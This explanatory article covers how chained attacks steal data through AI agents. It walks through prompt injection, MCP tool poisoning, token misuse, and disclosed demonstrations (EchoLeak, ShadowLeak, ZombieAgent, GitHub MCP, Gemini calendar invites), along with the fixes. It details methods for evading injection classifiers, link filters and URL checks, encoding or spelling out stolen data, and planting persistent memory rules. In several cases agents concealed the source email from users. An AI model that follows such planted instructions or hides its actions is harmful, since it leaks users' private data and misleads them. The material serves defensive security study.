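# How chained attacks steal data from AI agents: prompt injection, tool poisoning and session hijacking

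## How an AI agent can be made to leak data

An AI agent is a language model that can read data and take actions for a user by calling tools, which are functions that do things such as open a file, search a mailbox or send a message. Businesses connect agents to their email, accounts and source code so that employees can hand over a whole task in one typed request. An outsider who can place text where an agent will read it, such as in an email or on a web page, can sometimes use these connections to make the agent gather private records and send them out. Moving data to a destination its owner did not approve is called exfiltration. These thefts usually take several steps, and each step on its own tends to look like the agent's normal work.

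### Agents, tools and the Model Context Protocol

A language model only produces text. To use a tool, it writes a request with the tool's name and inputs, for example to search for every message from one supplier. Ordinary software around the model reads the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model is continuing. The model then writes another request or an answer. One job can take dozens of these rounds, and the results of early rounds influence later ones.

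The model also needs a description of each tool it can use. The tool's developer writes this description in plain language, and the software adds the full text to the model's input, where users seldom see it.

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three parts, the host, the server and the client. The host is the AI application, such as a chat program or a code editor. It holds the conversation, asks the user for consent and enforces the security rules. The server is the program that offers the tools, and it may run on the user's own machine or remotely. The client connects the host to a server, and the host creates a separate client for each one. An accounts department's host might therefore run separate clients for the ledger,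 email and a currency service.

Under the Model Context Protocol's published design principles, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. This isolates the server programs but not the text they supply, because the descriptions and results from every server go into the same model's input.

### Why a model follows a stranger's instructions

That input is a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. It contains the developer's rules, the user's request and any web page the agent has just fetched, one after another. Developers label each part with a role such as "user" or "tool" and train models to rank the roles. A model may use text from a tool to inform its answer but should never follow instructions in it. In modern systems, the role markers are special tokens that ordinary text cannot reproduce. The input therefore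 records the true source of every passage, but models turn out not to rely on that record.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, traced the failure to the way models represent who is speaking. They trained small classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal activity as it processed identical web text under different role labels. Only the labels varied, so the probes could learn only the labels' effect on that activity. The researchers then tested the probes on a conversation about gardening. Passages that the model had produced as private reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct labels, 83% with all labels removed, and 85% when the entire conversation was labelled as the user's words. The style of the text therefore affected the scores more than the labels did. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose with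 the role confusion that the probes measured, from 2% at the lowest level to 70% at the highest.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, tested newer models with planted text that copied both the style of a user's message and the formatting around it. In one test, the planted request and the real one came from the same pool of everyday tasks, so a model had no reason to refuse either because of its content. Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out the planted task 72.5% of the time, and every other model did so more than 95% of the time. In another test, which included openly malicious tasks, Claude Opus 5 complied with 29.7% of requests planted in tool results and 28.6% of the same requests from the user, so the source made almost no difference. The source made some difference to Claude Opus 4.8, which complied with 22.0% of the planted requests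 and 34.8% of those from the user. No tool in the set-up filtered the planted characters, which gave the attacker unusual freedom, so the rates are not forecasts for a finished product with its own defences.

Experts disagree about whether this weakness can be cured. David C's article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can stop SQL injection completely by separating commands from data, so that the database never treats the form's contents as a command. David C argues that a language model has no such division and only predicts the next token, so the weakness may never go away. Edelman and colleagues are more optimistic in principle. They point out that a very small network could assign roles correctly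 by looking back to the last genuine marker, and that models learned worse cues because those cues worked about as well on the training data. On that account the fault lies in training, but it is hard to train away: when they taught one model, Qwen3.5-27B, to resist imitations of a user's style, it remained vulnerable to imitations of the formatting. David C's practical advice applies on either view. Designers should assume that an attacker can fool the model, and should limit what it can do with safeguards that do not depend on its judgement.

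### Injection, poisoning and hijacking

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve the candidate for interview. The applicant doesn't need access to the system because the recruiter gives it the CV.

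Tool poisoning puts the hidden instructions in a tool's description or other metadata instead. The security company Invariant Labs described the technique in April 2025 in *MCP Security Notification*, which includes two demonstrations on the coding agent Cursor. In the first, a tool that supposedly added two numbers carried a hidden request in its description. Cursor's agent read the researchers' private login keys and passed them to the tool's server in a spare field. Cursor asked for confirmation before the call, but the dialog did not show the field's full contents. The second demonstration used the adding tool's description to change how the agent handled a trusted email tool from a different server. The agent did not have to call the adding tool for this to work. It sent every message to the attacker's address, even when the user had named another recipient.

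A tool's maker can change its description after a user has read it and approved the tool. This trick is known as a rug pull.

Session hijacking works on a service and needs no deception of the model. The attacker takes over a connection or login that the service already trusts, generally by obtaining the string that identifies it. One such string is an access token, which lets whoever holds it act with a user's permissions. Another is a state handle, an identifier passed between tool calls that lets a server resume earlier work. Suppose a server numbers its half-finished expense claims in order. A user with claim 1041 asks for claim 1042 and receives a colleague's bank details. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* require servers not to treat possession of a handle as proof of identity, and recommend tying each handle to the user who received it. (Versions of the protocol up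 to November 2025 also had session IDs, which raise a similar problem.)

To exfiltrate data, an attacker needs an exit channel, a route by which the data leaves. Displaying an image from the web can be enough, because the agent has to send a request to the image's address. If the attacker owns the server and the agent has added a customer's phone number to the end of the address, the request alone delivers the number to the attacker.

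### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) argues that an agent is open to data theft when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can place instructions in the untrusted content that cause the agent to fetch the private data and send it out.

This kind of theft fails if the agent lacks any one of the three abilities. An agent that reads only text its owner trusts never sees the attacker's instructions. If it does see them but has no access to private data, it has nothing worth sending. An agent that cannot send data outside can still collect what the attacker asks for, but the attacker never receives it. This argument does not depend on how well the model resists deception, which is important given the results above. Willison is suspicious of products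 that promise to catch 95% of attacks, because 95% is a failing grade in web application security.

Removing any of the three abilities is difficult. People install agents to work on private data, and an agent that handles email must read what strangers write, so the remaining option is to stop it from sending data out. In the cases Willison lists, which researchers reported in products from ChatGPT to Amazon Q and Slack, vendors usually responded by blocking the route the data took out. But no vendor controls the combination of abilities when users pick the tools themselves, as MCP encourages them to do. Willison had warned earlier, in writing about MCP, that mixing tools can easily bring the three abilities together. A single email tool can supply all three, because the mailbox holds private messages, anyone can write to it, and the agent can send from it.

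The removal also has to be complete. A company might block its agent from the web and incoming mail and believe that it has shut out untrusted content, while an outside developer can still edit one of the tool descriptions. Taking abilities away from the agent doesn't protect against stolen tokens, because someone who holds one can query the service directly, without the agent.

### Four links, and the seven stages of "promptware"

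Stealing data through an agent takes four steps: entry, takeover, collection and exit. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) divide attacks into seven stages: initial access, privilege escalation, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement, and actions on objective. They argue that prompt injection has grown into a kind of malware, which they call promptware, and they borrow the idea of a kill chain from network security, where it means the sequence of stages in an intrusion.

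| Link | What happens | Nearest promptware stage |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The attacker's text reaches the model, or a stolen credential reaches a service | Initial access |
| Takeover | The agent acts on the text, or the service accepts the credential | Privilege escalation, where the model would otherwise refuse |
| Collection | The agent or the attacker reads private data | Reconnaissance, then actions on objective |
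| Exit | The data reaches a destination its owner did not approve | Actions on objective |

The match is loosest at takeover. Brodt and colleagues use "privilege escalation" to mean jailbreaking, which is getting a model to do something it was trained or told to refuse. Data theft often needs no jailbreak, because the agent already searches mailboxes and sends messages as part of its normal work. They accept that initial access may be enough when the planted request is for ordinary actions like these.

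Three of the kill chain's seven stages have no link of their own. Persistence keeps the attacker's instructions in place after the assistant first reads them, for example in its long-term memory. Command and control lets the attacker send new instructions to an assistant that already carries earlier ones, and lateral movement spreads instructions to other agents or users. These stages prolong or widen a theft, but an attacker can steal data without them. The kill chain puts the entire theft in its last stage. Separating collection from exit is useful because different controls apply: permissions limit what an agent can read, while an allowlist, a list of the only destinations or actions permitted, limits where it can send data.

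Brodt and colleagues sorted thirty-six studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 by the number of stages each one covered. None covered more than five. Attacks with four or more stages made up none of the three cases in 2023, seven of twelve in 2024, and fifteen of twenty-one in 2025 and January 2026. That makes twenty-two, where the abstract has "at least twenty-one". They interpret this as steady growth in sophistication. The jump after 2023 is clear, though it starts from only three cases, and the later rise from 58% to 71% is modest for samples this small. Many of the thirty-six are also researchers' demonstrations, so the trend is better evidence of what attackers could do than of what they have done.

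### An invented example: the accounts agent

Larkfield, an imaginary food wholesaler, gives its accounts clerks an agent. It can read the purchase ledger and a shared folder, query the company's internal services and send email. The IT manager has also approved a currency converter from a small outside developer. (The poisoned tool here resembles one in a finance workflow that Microsoft's *Securing AI agents* (2026) describes.)

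**Entry.** Some weeks after the approval, an intruder breaks into the developer's account and adds a few sentences to the converter's description. Larkfield relies on the IT manager's review to prevent this, but the review fails because nobody compares the current description with the one the manager read.

**Takeover.** A clerk asks which invoices from a Danish supplier are overdue. The host gives the model the descriptions of all its tools, including the sentences the attacker added to one of them, and the agent follows those sentences as if they were part of the clerk's request. The attack can work even if the agent never runs the poisoned tool, as in Invariant Labs' email demonstration.

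**Collection.** The agent copies suppliers' bank details from the ledger, which the clerk is entitled to see. It also searches the shared folder and finds an access token that a contractor left in a settings file. Larkfield's login system had issued this token to the finance director for use with the document store. The agent presents it to the payroll service, which returns the salary records. The clerk's limited permissions should prevent this, but they fail because the payroll service checks only that a token is genuine, not which service it was issued for. The Model Context Protocol forbids MCP servers from accepting tokens issued for other services, since one stolen token can then open several connected services.

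The data leaves when the agent emails all of it to an address that looks like the auditors'. Larkfield's allowlist doesn't block the email because it permits the email tool and doesn't restrict recipients. The clerk still gets a correct list of overdue invoices.

None of the three techniques would have been enough alone. The poisoned description gave the intruder control of an agent that could read only what a clerk can. The token gave access to the payroll records, but the intruder did not have it and could not have reached an internal service from outside even with it. The agent could use the token and reach the service. The data could then leave by email, which the company's network was bound to allow.

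The fixes also differ in how much they would have prevented. If the host had stored a fingerprint of the approved description and refused any other, as Invariant Labs recommend, the chain would have stopped at entry. A stricter payroll service would have protected the salaries but not the bank details. A list of permitted recipients would have kept both inside the company, though it would have inconvenienced clerks whenever they had to write to a new supplier. If the email included the token, removing the converter would not end the theft, because the document store still accepts that token. If the store is reachable from the internet, the intruder can keep reading the finance director's files until Larkfield revokes the token.

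## Leaks through web addresses: EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

Larkfield's agent could send email, so the intruder had an obvious way to get the records out. Many assistants cannot send anything without the user's approval, but nearly all can open a web page or display a picture, and either can leak data.

The request itself delivers the data, as with the customer's phone number in the earlier example. The attacker writes an address with a gap in it, gets an assistant to fill the gap with private data, and reads the result in the server's log. The data usually goes at the end of the address, but Microsoft (2025) notes that it can also go in front of the attacker's domain name.

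Some piece of software still has to request the address. If the assistant merely writes a link in its answer, nothing happens until the user clicks. A picture needs no click, because the browser loads it while displaying the answer. Some chat apps make ordinary links just as dangerous. The security company PromptArmor warns that apps such as Slack and Telegram fetch linked pages to show a preview, so data can leak as soon as the agent's message arrives. An agent with a browsing tool can also make the request itself. (In other attacks, such as Reprompt, a link carries instructions into the assistant instead of carrying data out.)

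### EchoLeak: one email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. When an employee asks a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, files and chats for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An outsider without access to Copilot can still put text in the mailbox it searches by emailing the employee.

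In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research team at the security company Aim Security, turned this into an attack called EchoLeak and reported it privately to Microsoft. EchoLeak is a "zero-click" attack because the attacker only had to send one email and the victim didn't have to click anything. The researchers built it as a demonstration, and Microsoft said that no customers were affected. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a Spanish public register of software flaws, lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10.

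The email could reach the model only if Copilot retrieved it as relevant to something the employee asked. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how the researchers arranged this. Retrieval systems often turn each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places passages with similar meanings close together, and fetch the passages closest to the question. Such a system would retrieve a short email only for a narrow range of questions, so the researchers wrote a very long one that the system would split into pieces. Each piece had a heading on a common office subject, such as onboarding or leave of absence, followed by the same instructions. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying".

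They had first considered scattering the copies by altering random characters. In a trial on one of OpenAI's embedding models, the similarity score between a text and its altered copy could be as low as 0.7, lower than the score between the phrases "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". But they did not know which embedding model Copilot used, so they could not tune the alterations to it. The headings were enough to make Copilot retrieve the email for questions on various topics, although Ravia gives no success rate. The attack still required the employee to ask Copilot about a subject that the email covered.

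**Takeover.** Microsoft screened incoming text with a classifier, a model trained to recognise injected instructions. The researchers got past it by writing their email as if to the human recipient, without mentioning AI, assistants or Copilot. Ravia blames a shortage of realistic training examples, but more examples might not have solved the problem, because colleagues routinely email each other requests to look something up, and this email became an injection only because a model read it.

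**Collection.** The instructions were to put the most sensitive item in the model's input into a web address. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes Copilot as digging into internal files. In Ravia's narrower account, the attack could take anything already in the input, including the conversation so far and whatever Copilot had fetched to answer the employee's question. What an attacker gained would therefore have depended on what the employee had been asking about. File permissions did not help, because the employee was entitled to see all of this data. Ravia calls this failure an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source directs the model to trusted data without the user's consent.

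To get data out, the researchers had to bypass a Microsoft filter that removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers before the user could click them. Copilot wrote its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, in which a link's address can sit next to the link's text or elsewhere in the document under a label. The filter recognised only addresses next to the text, so the researchers had Copilot use labels. The filter had the same gap for pictures, which could send data out without a click from the user.

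The browser then blocked the picture because the attacker's server was not in the content security policy of Copilot's web page. This policy lists the domains from which a browser may load each kind of content. It had about thirty entries, most of them for Microsoft's own services. The researchers searched these for a service that would fetch an outside address on request. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but it required the victim to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. They found another in Teams that needed no invitation. The browser requested the picture from Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams passed the request to the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address.

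The researchers also asked the "recipient" never to mention the email, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of its list of sources. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a victim would have noticed at most what looked like a broken picture.

The classifier checked the email's wording, the link filter checked for only one way of writing links, and the browser checked only the first server the request went to. None of them checked whether private data was being sent to an outsider.

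### Microsoft's fix

Aim Security's chief technology officer, Adir Gruss, told Goldman that Microsoft attempted a fix in April 2025 and found further problems in May. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft completed the repair on its own servers that month, and both companies published on June 11. Microsoft said in a statement that it had updated its products and customers did not have to do anything, but it did not say which of the gaps it had closed. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now removes labelled links and embedded pictures from outside content. They also mention reports of an option to keep external messages out of some answers, which would stop the attack at entry but make Copilot less useful to anyone who deals with customers by email.

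Reddy and Gujral also rate eight kinds of defence against EchoLeak. They expect four to stop the automatic leak: a list of permitted addresses, a strict content security policy, a proxy that fetches only pictures with a valid signature, and human approval. These ratings are opinions, because they did not reproduce the attack or run experiments. They rate a default of using only internal sources as insufficient, but write elsewhere that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses outside emails to answer questions about internal projects. The second claim is more convincing, because a model cannot follow instructions it never receives.

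In July 2025 Microsoft set out its general approach, which distinguishes probabilistic defences from deterministic ones. Probabilistic defences, such as classifiers, make an attack less likely to succeed, while deterministic defences guarantee that a particular attack fails, whatever the model does. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where possible, and cites its block on leaks through Markdown images, which it introduced after a report from the security researcher Johann Rehberger. But a deterministic defence guarantees protection only against the attack its designers had in mind. During EchoLeak, the content security policy, which is also a fixed rule, worked as written and did not stop the leak.

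Rehberger's work also qualifies the claim that EchoLeak was the first zero-click attack of its kind. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, he recalls reporting a zero-click leak to OpenAI in early 2023. He reported the same problem in Bing Chat to Microsoft, which responded that May with a content security policy. Ravia claims EchoLeak was first on narrower grounds, because earlier attacks either required the user to direct the chatbot to a malicious page or let the attacker obtain only limited data.

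The Next Web reported that the security company Varonis disclosed a later Copilot flaw, SearchLeak, in June 2026. One click on a genuine Microsoft link could expose emails and files. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* states that the company has fully mitigated the flaw.

### Approved domains that pass data on

Willison has collected several examples of similar holes in other companies' lists of approved domains. He reports no thefts in the three that follow.

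The email program Superhuman let its AI assistant display pictures from the Google domain that hosts documents. The same domain hosts Google Forms, and a form can accept answers through its web address. Hidden instructions in one email could therefore make the assistant submit the contents of dozens of other emails to an attacker's form. Superhuman treated the report of this flaw as urgent and fixed it.

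Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, had left an expired domain on the list of trusted domains for its Agentforce assistant. Researchers at Noma Security bought the domain and submitted instructions through a public form for sales enquiries. When an employee asked the assistant about the enquiry, it displayed a picture from that domain whose web address contained customers' email addresses. Salesforce corrected the list and also blocked the agent from producing links to untrusted domains.

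Microsoft's Copilot Cowork agent could email its own user without approval. The program that displayed these messages loaded images from outside servers, so the user leaked data by opening one. The leaked data could include links for downloading files from the user's storage without a login. A list of permitted recipients, which would have protected Larkfield, would not have prevented this leak because the recipient was the user.

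A company adds a domain to such a list because it trusts the domain's owner. But other people may be able to use services on that domain, and its ownership may have changed since it was listed. Network allowlists, which limit the servers an agent's own programs can contact, have the same weakness.

### ShadowLeak: a request from OpenAI's own servers

EchoLeak and the leaks through other companies' lists all required a picture to load on the user's screen. *ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes an attack that displayed nothing. It targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends five to thirty minutes reading sources and then writes a report. Users can connect Deep Research to Gmail and let it browse the web during the same task, which gives it all three parts of Willison's trifecta.

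ShadowLeak was also a research demonstration. The attack began with an email about a company restructuring, which contained instructions that an attacker could hide in tiny or white text. The researchers put a second email containing an employee's name and address in the same inbox. They then asked Deep Research to study the day's emails about a new employee. It read both messages, collected the name and address, and opened a web address that contained them.

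Taking over the agent was harder than in EchoLeak, because the agent had to perform a suspicious action itself instead of just writing a link. The main defense was the model's training, with some further checks on the addresses it tried to open. A plain instruction to send the data failed, as did one that presented the transfer as the user's own request. The researchers then asked the agent about its tools and learned the name of the one that opens web pages. At the time, ChatGPT displayed some of its reasoning, which helped them see where each attempt failed. When they named the tool in the email, the agent sometimes tried the address, but the request often failed. Adding instructions to retry improved the results, although the agent sometimes left out the personal details.

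Finally, Radware's researchers told the agent to encode the details in Base64, claiming this was for security. Base64 rewrites data in a limited set of characters and uses no key, so anyone can reverse it. The attack then worked in every repeated test, though Radware does not say how many it ran. Radware thinks the security claim led the model to comply, while the software that carried out the request received only a seemingly meaningless string. This fits the results, but Radware inferred it without seeing how OpenAI's software worked.

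A company normally watches for data theft at its own boundary. It may route employees' web traffic through a gateway that inspects it, run monitoring software on laptops and restrict what browsers can load. In ShadowLeak the employee's computer never contacted the attacker. Deep Research runs in OpenAI's data centres, and the request went from there straight to the attacker's server. The company's network carried only the employee's normal session with ChatGPT, and the only record of the leak was outside the company. (EchoLeak might have been hard to spot too, since the browser's request went to Microsoft Teams.)

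OpenAI had been checking the addresses of pictures in ChatGPT's answers since December 2023, but Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses that the agent could open itself.

Radware, which sells a product to protect agents, recommends removing hidden text from emails before an agent reads them and monitoring whether the agent's actions still match the user's request. It considers monitoring the stronger measure. Removing hidden text would not have stopped EchoLeak, whose instructions could pass for ordinary correspondence.

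Radware reported ShadowLeak to OpenAI on June 18, 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and acknowledged it on September 3, and Radware announced it publicly on September 18. After the fix, ChatGPT would open an address only exactly as given and refused to add anything to the end, even when told to, so it could no longer insert stolen data into the attacker's address.

### ZombieAgent: one address for each character

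Eight days after that announcement, Radware's researcher Zvika Babo reported a way around the new rule. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes the attack, which was again a demonstration. The attack arrived in an email and took over ChatGPT when the user asked it to do anything with Gmail. ChatGPT read the inbox and followed the instructions it found there. It collected private details as before, and only the method of sending them out was new.

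The email contained a list of prepared addresses, one for each letter of the alphabet, one for each digit and one for a space. ChatGPT opened them in the order that spelled out the data, and the attacker read it from the server's log. A nine-character name, counting the space, took nine requests. ChatGPT never changed an address, so it never broke OpenAI's rule. The rule kept private data out of the addresses themselves, but the attacker could still recover it from the order of the requests.

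Standard information theory gives the capacity of this channel. If an agent chooses one of N equally likely addresses, the choice conveys log₂ N bits. Twenty-six letters, ten digits and a space make 37 symbols, and log₂ 37 is about 5.2. A 16-digit card number spelled out one digit at a time takes 16 requests. This wastes some capacity, because a digit has only ten possible values and conveys 3.3 bits. The entire number contains about 53 bits, so a perfect code with 37 symbols would need only 11 requests, but the model would have to convert the number without making a mistake. An attacker can save more by preparing a longer list in which each address represents a group of digits:

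| Prepared addresses | Bits per request | Requests for a 16-digit number |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (one digit each) | 3.3 | 16 |
| 37 (letters, digits and space) | 5.2 | 16 |
| 100 (two digits each) | 6.6 | 8 |
| 1,000 (three digits each) | 10.0 | 6 |
| 10,000 (four digits each) | 13.3 | 4 |

OpenAI's first fix therefore reduced the damage but did not prevent it. ShadowLeak sent a name and address in a single request. ZombieAgent needed one request per character, so a 2,000-character email would take 2,000 requests, which would be slow and easy to notice for anyone watching the agent's traffic. Attackers could still steal short secrets quickly. ZombieAgent also converted everything to lower case and had no punctuation in its alphabet, so many passwords and access tokens would have arrived damaged unless the attacker added addresses for the missing characters.

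Requests can also arrive out of order, and a browser that stores copies of pages may not request the same address twice, so a repeated character could be lost. Radware solved both problems by preparing a separate address for each character in each position, so the agent never has to open the same one twice. A block of ten positions needs 260 addresses for letters and 100 for digits. A 16-digit card number needs 160, ten for each position.

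### Keeping control and spreading

Radware used ChatGPT's memory, which stores facts about the user between conversations, to extend ZombieAgent beyond a single theft. OpenAI had anticipated this and prevented ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat once it had used a connected service such as Gmail. ChatGPT also would not open an attacker's addresses if they came from memory.

The researchers found that the opposite order still worked, with ChatGPT reading its memory first and then using Gmail. They wrote a file with hidden instructions and, acting as the victim, shared it with ChatGPT. The instructions added two rules to ChatGPT's memory. Whenever the user wrote anything, ChatGPT was to open a particular email from the attacker and carry out the commands in it. It was also to save any sensitive information the user mentioned. The prepared addresses stayed in the email, so the ban on addresses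 from memory did not apply. From then on, ChatGPT leaked data before it answered each message, even in new chats.

This is persistence as Brodt and colleagues define it. It may also give the attacker command and control, if they can change the instructions by sending another email with the same subject line. Radware also demonstrated how the attack could spread. ChatGPT leaked addresses from the victim's inbox, and the attacker's server automatically sent the same malicious email to each address.

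The outside company that handles OpenAI's vulnerability reports reproduced the attack on September 30, 2025. OpenAI fixed the flaw on December 16, and Radware (2026) made the attack public on January 8.

### Opening only addresses that are already public

After the December fix, ChatGPT opened links from emails only if they appeared in a well-known public index or the user had supplied them in the chat, according to Goodin's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* (2026). An attacker could no longer invent a set of addresses and have ChatGPT open them the same day.

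In late January, OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explained the principle behind the company's safeguards. OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that records the addresses it finds on the public web and has no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before an agent loads an address automatically, software checks whether the crawler has already recorded that exact address. If it has, the address is unlikely to contain a user's private data. If it hasn't, the agent must try another site, or the user sees a warning and decides whether to open the address.

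OpenAI considered relying on a list of reputable sites and found it inadequate. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors, so a request can start at a trusted domain and end at an attacker's server, much as EchoLeak's request passed through Teams. A strict list would also cause frequent warnings, which people learn to click through.

OpenAI applies the same mechanism, which it calls Safe Url, to page visits in its Atlas browser and in Deep Research. It asks users to confirm every link to websites that ask crawlers not to catalogue them. The warnings rely on users being able to read what they are shown, and ShadowLeak's Base64 string would have looked like random characters to most people.

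OpenAI promises only to prevent private data from leaking through the address itself when an agent loads something. It does not claim that the page is truthful or free of hostile instructions. Embrace The Red discusses an exception to this promise, and OpenAI's technical paper on the safeguards acknowledges it. If an attacker assigns one address to each letter, the order in which the agent opens them can spell out a secret, even though every address is public and contains nothing private. Rehberger described this trick in 2023, and it still works if the addresses are already in the index. Anyone with a large blog probably has the 36 indexed pages needed to cover letters and digits, and a site with thousands of pages could carry far more data with each request.

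The index does make the attack harder to prepare, because the pages must exist and the crawler must have found them before the attack begins. Rehberger suggests that OpenAI could also prevent an agent from requesting the same address twice in a session, or could reuse a saved copy of the page. Either measure would disrupt a list of 36 addresses whenever a character repeated. Neither would stop Radware's version with separate addresses for each position, though the attacker would then need 160 indexed pages for a card number. Rehberger had not tested whether OpenAI already did either. He also doubts that every team at OpenAI will apply the safeguards, because its iPhone and Mac apps once lacked the earlier check on pictures.

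Anthropic's Claude chat app had a similar rule with a similar gap. Claude could open only addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned, except that it could also follow links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul used this exception in another demonstration. Paul built a website that claimed to need the user's name and offered a link for each letter. Each link led to a page with more letters, so Claude spelled out the name by following links. The order in which Claude followed them gave the order of the letters, so no numbering was needed, and the site could create each page as Claude reached it. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer, all from what Claude remembered of earlier chats. The site showed these pages only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person who checked it would have seen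 nothing wrong.

Anthropic told Paul that it had already found the problem internally, and it fixed it by stopping Claude from following links on pages it had opened. Claude can still open addresses returned by the search tool. To repeat the attack, an attacker would first have to get a page for each letter into the search results, an obstacle similar to the one OpenAI's index creates.

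## Leaks through ordinary writes: GitHub, Google Calendar and ServiceNow

Many agents can post comments, create calendar events or update records in services their owners use every day. If an outsider can read what an agent writes there, the agent can leak data through an ordinary write. Checks on web addresses do not help in this case because the agent does not need to contact an unfamiliar server.

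### A public issue on GitHub

GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone can open an issue on a public repository, usually to report a bug, and anyone can read its pull requests, which are proposed changes to the files. GitHub publishes an MCP server that lets an agent use a person's account to read issues and files and to open pull requests. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how a stranger could use a single issue to reach that person's private repositories.

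The researchers built a demonstration account with a public Pacman game and several private repositories, then opened an issue on the game. The issue praised the project, complained that its author deserved more recognition, and asked for a chapter about the author based on the README files of all their repositories. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison identified the set-up as a case of the lethal trifecta.

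The user asked Claude 4 Opus, running in the Claude Desktop app, to look at the game's open issues. Claude found the planted issue, read the private repositories and put details from them into a pull request on the game's public repository. Anyone could then read the name of a private project, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so a careful user could have refused the pull request. Invariant Labs notes that many people choose "Always Allow" and stop checking the calls. The model's safety training didn't prevent the leak either, and many off-the-shelf injection detectors miss this attack. The issue looked like an admirer's request for better documentation.

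Unlike in tool poisoning, the tools and their descriptions were genuine, and the server's code worked as intended. The agent used the user's account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains, and the user was allowed to read the issue, read the private files and open a pull request. The data leaked because the agent did these things in that order, starting with an issue written by a stranger. Invariant Labs therefore argues that GitHub cannot fix this by patching its server, and that developers have to fix it in the system around the agent.

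Its main suggestion is to limit each session to one repository. Software between the agent and the server checks that each call names the same repository as earlier calls, and stops the agent if it doesn't. With this limit, the agent in the demonstration would have read the issue on the Pacman game but could not have opened any private repository, so it would have had nothing private to publish.

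This rule doesn't depend on recognising a malicious instruction, but it also blocks harmless work, such as copying a bug fix from one project to another. Restricting the agent's access token to the public game would have had a similar effect, but Invariant Labs, which makes software that enforces the session rule, considers token permissions too rigid. Labels that record who may read each piece of data could block the public write and still allow private repositories to share code.

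Invariant Labs may also underestimate what GitHub could do. The session rule needs only the tool and repository names in each call. GitHub's server receives both, so GitHub could offer the same limit. But GitHub could not track private data once that data moves into another company's tool, such as an email program.

### Secrets posted back on the same thread

Some projects run a coding agent automatically on each new pull request, before any person has read it. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes an attack on such agents that Elad Meged of Novee Security demonstrated. The attacker opens a pull request with a tidy bug report that contains a few commands. The agent gets approval to run them and posts their output on the same thread, where the attacker can read it.

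Meged tested this on Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's own repositories, using the companies' default configurations. Anthropic's agent leaked secrets. Limiting each session to one repository would probably not have prevented this, because the agent could receive the commands and post the results within the repository it was working on.

Meged blames the harness, the software around the model that approves commands and handles their output. The harness approved a command because it looked safe, and later published the output by default. Either decision might be reasonable alone, but together they let a stranger get a secret by asking for it.

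Anthropic fixed the flaws Meged reported and paid him bounties. Each fix changed what counted as safe, and he used that change to decide where to look next. In the final round he recovered secrets without connecting to an attacker's server, writing anything or leaving a log entry. Google's advisory gave the flaw in its own software the maximum severity of 10. When the software ran a command, it did not enforce the restrictions an operator had placed on the agent.

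### A calendar invitation that waits for a question

Google's assistant, Gemini, answers questions about a user's calendar by reading the titles, times, attendees and descriptions of events, as Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) explains. An outsider can get Gemini to read their text by sending an invitation, because the sender writes the description.

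In January 2026 the security company Miggo disclosed a demonstration that used such an invitation. The invitation's description contained instructions in everyday language, which had no effect until the user asked Gemini about their schedule, for example whether they had any meetings on Tuesday. Gemini then read the invitation along with the other events. As instructed, it summarised all of the user's meetings for a particular day and put the summary in the description of a new event, while showing the user only a harmless answer.

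Miggo told The Hacker News that many companies' calendar settings made the new event visible to the attacker, so the leak depended on the settings at the victim's employer. Miggo also said the attack needed no action from the user. But as with EchoLeak, the user had to ask the assistant a question, so the attacker could not choose when the theft would happen.

Google used a separate model to look for malicious instructions. According to Dataconomy (2026), it missed these because they looked harmless. People often ask assistants to summarise their meetings and create events, so the wording alone did little to distinguish the attack from a normal request. Microsoft's classifier had the same difficulty with the EchoLeak email.

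Google Calendar's privacy controls failed for a different reason. They prevented the attacker from opening the user's private meetings, but Gemini had the user's own access and copied the details into a new event that more people could see. The privacy setting on the original meetings did not apply to the new event.

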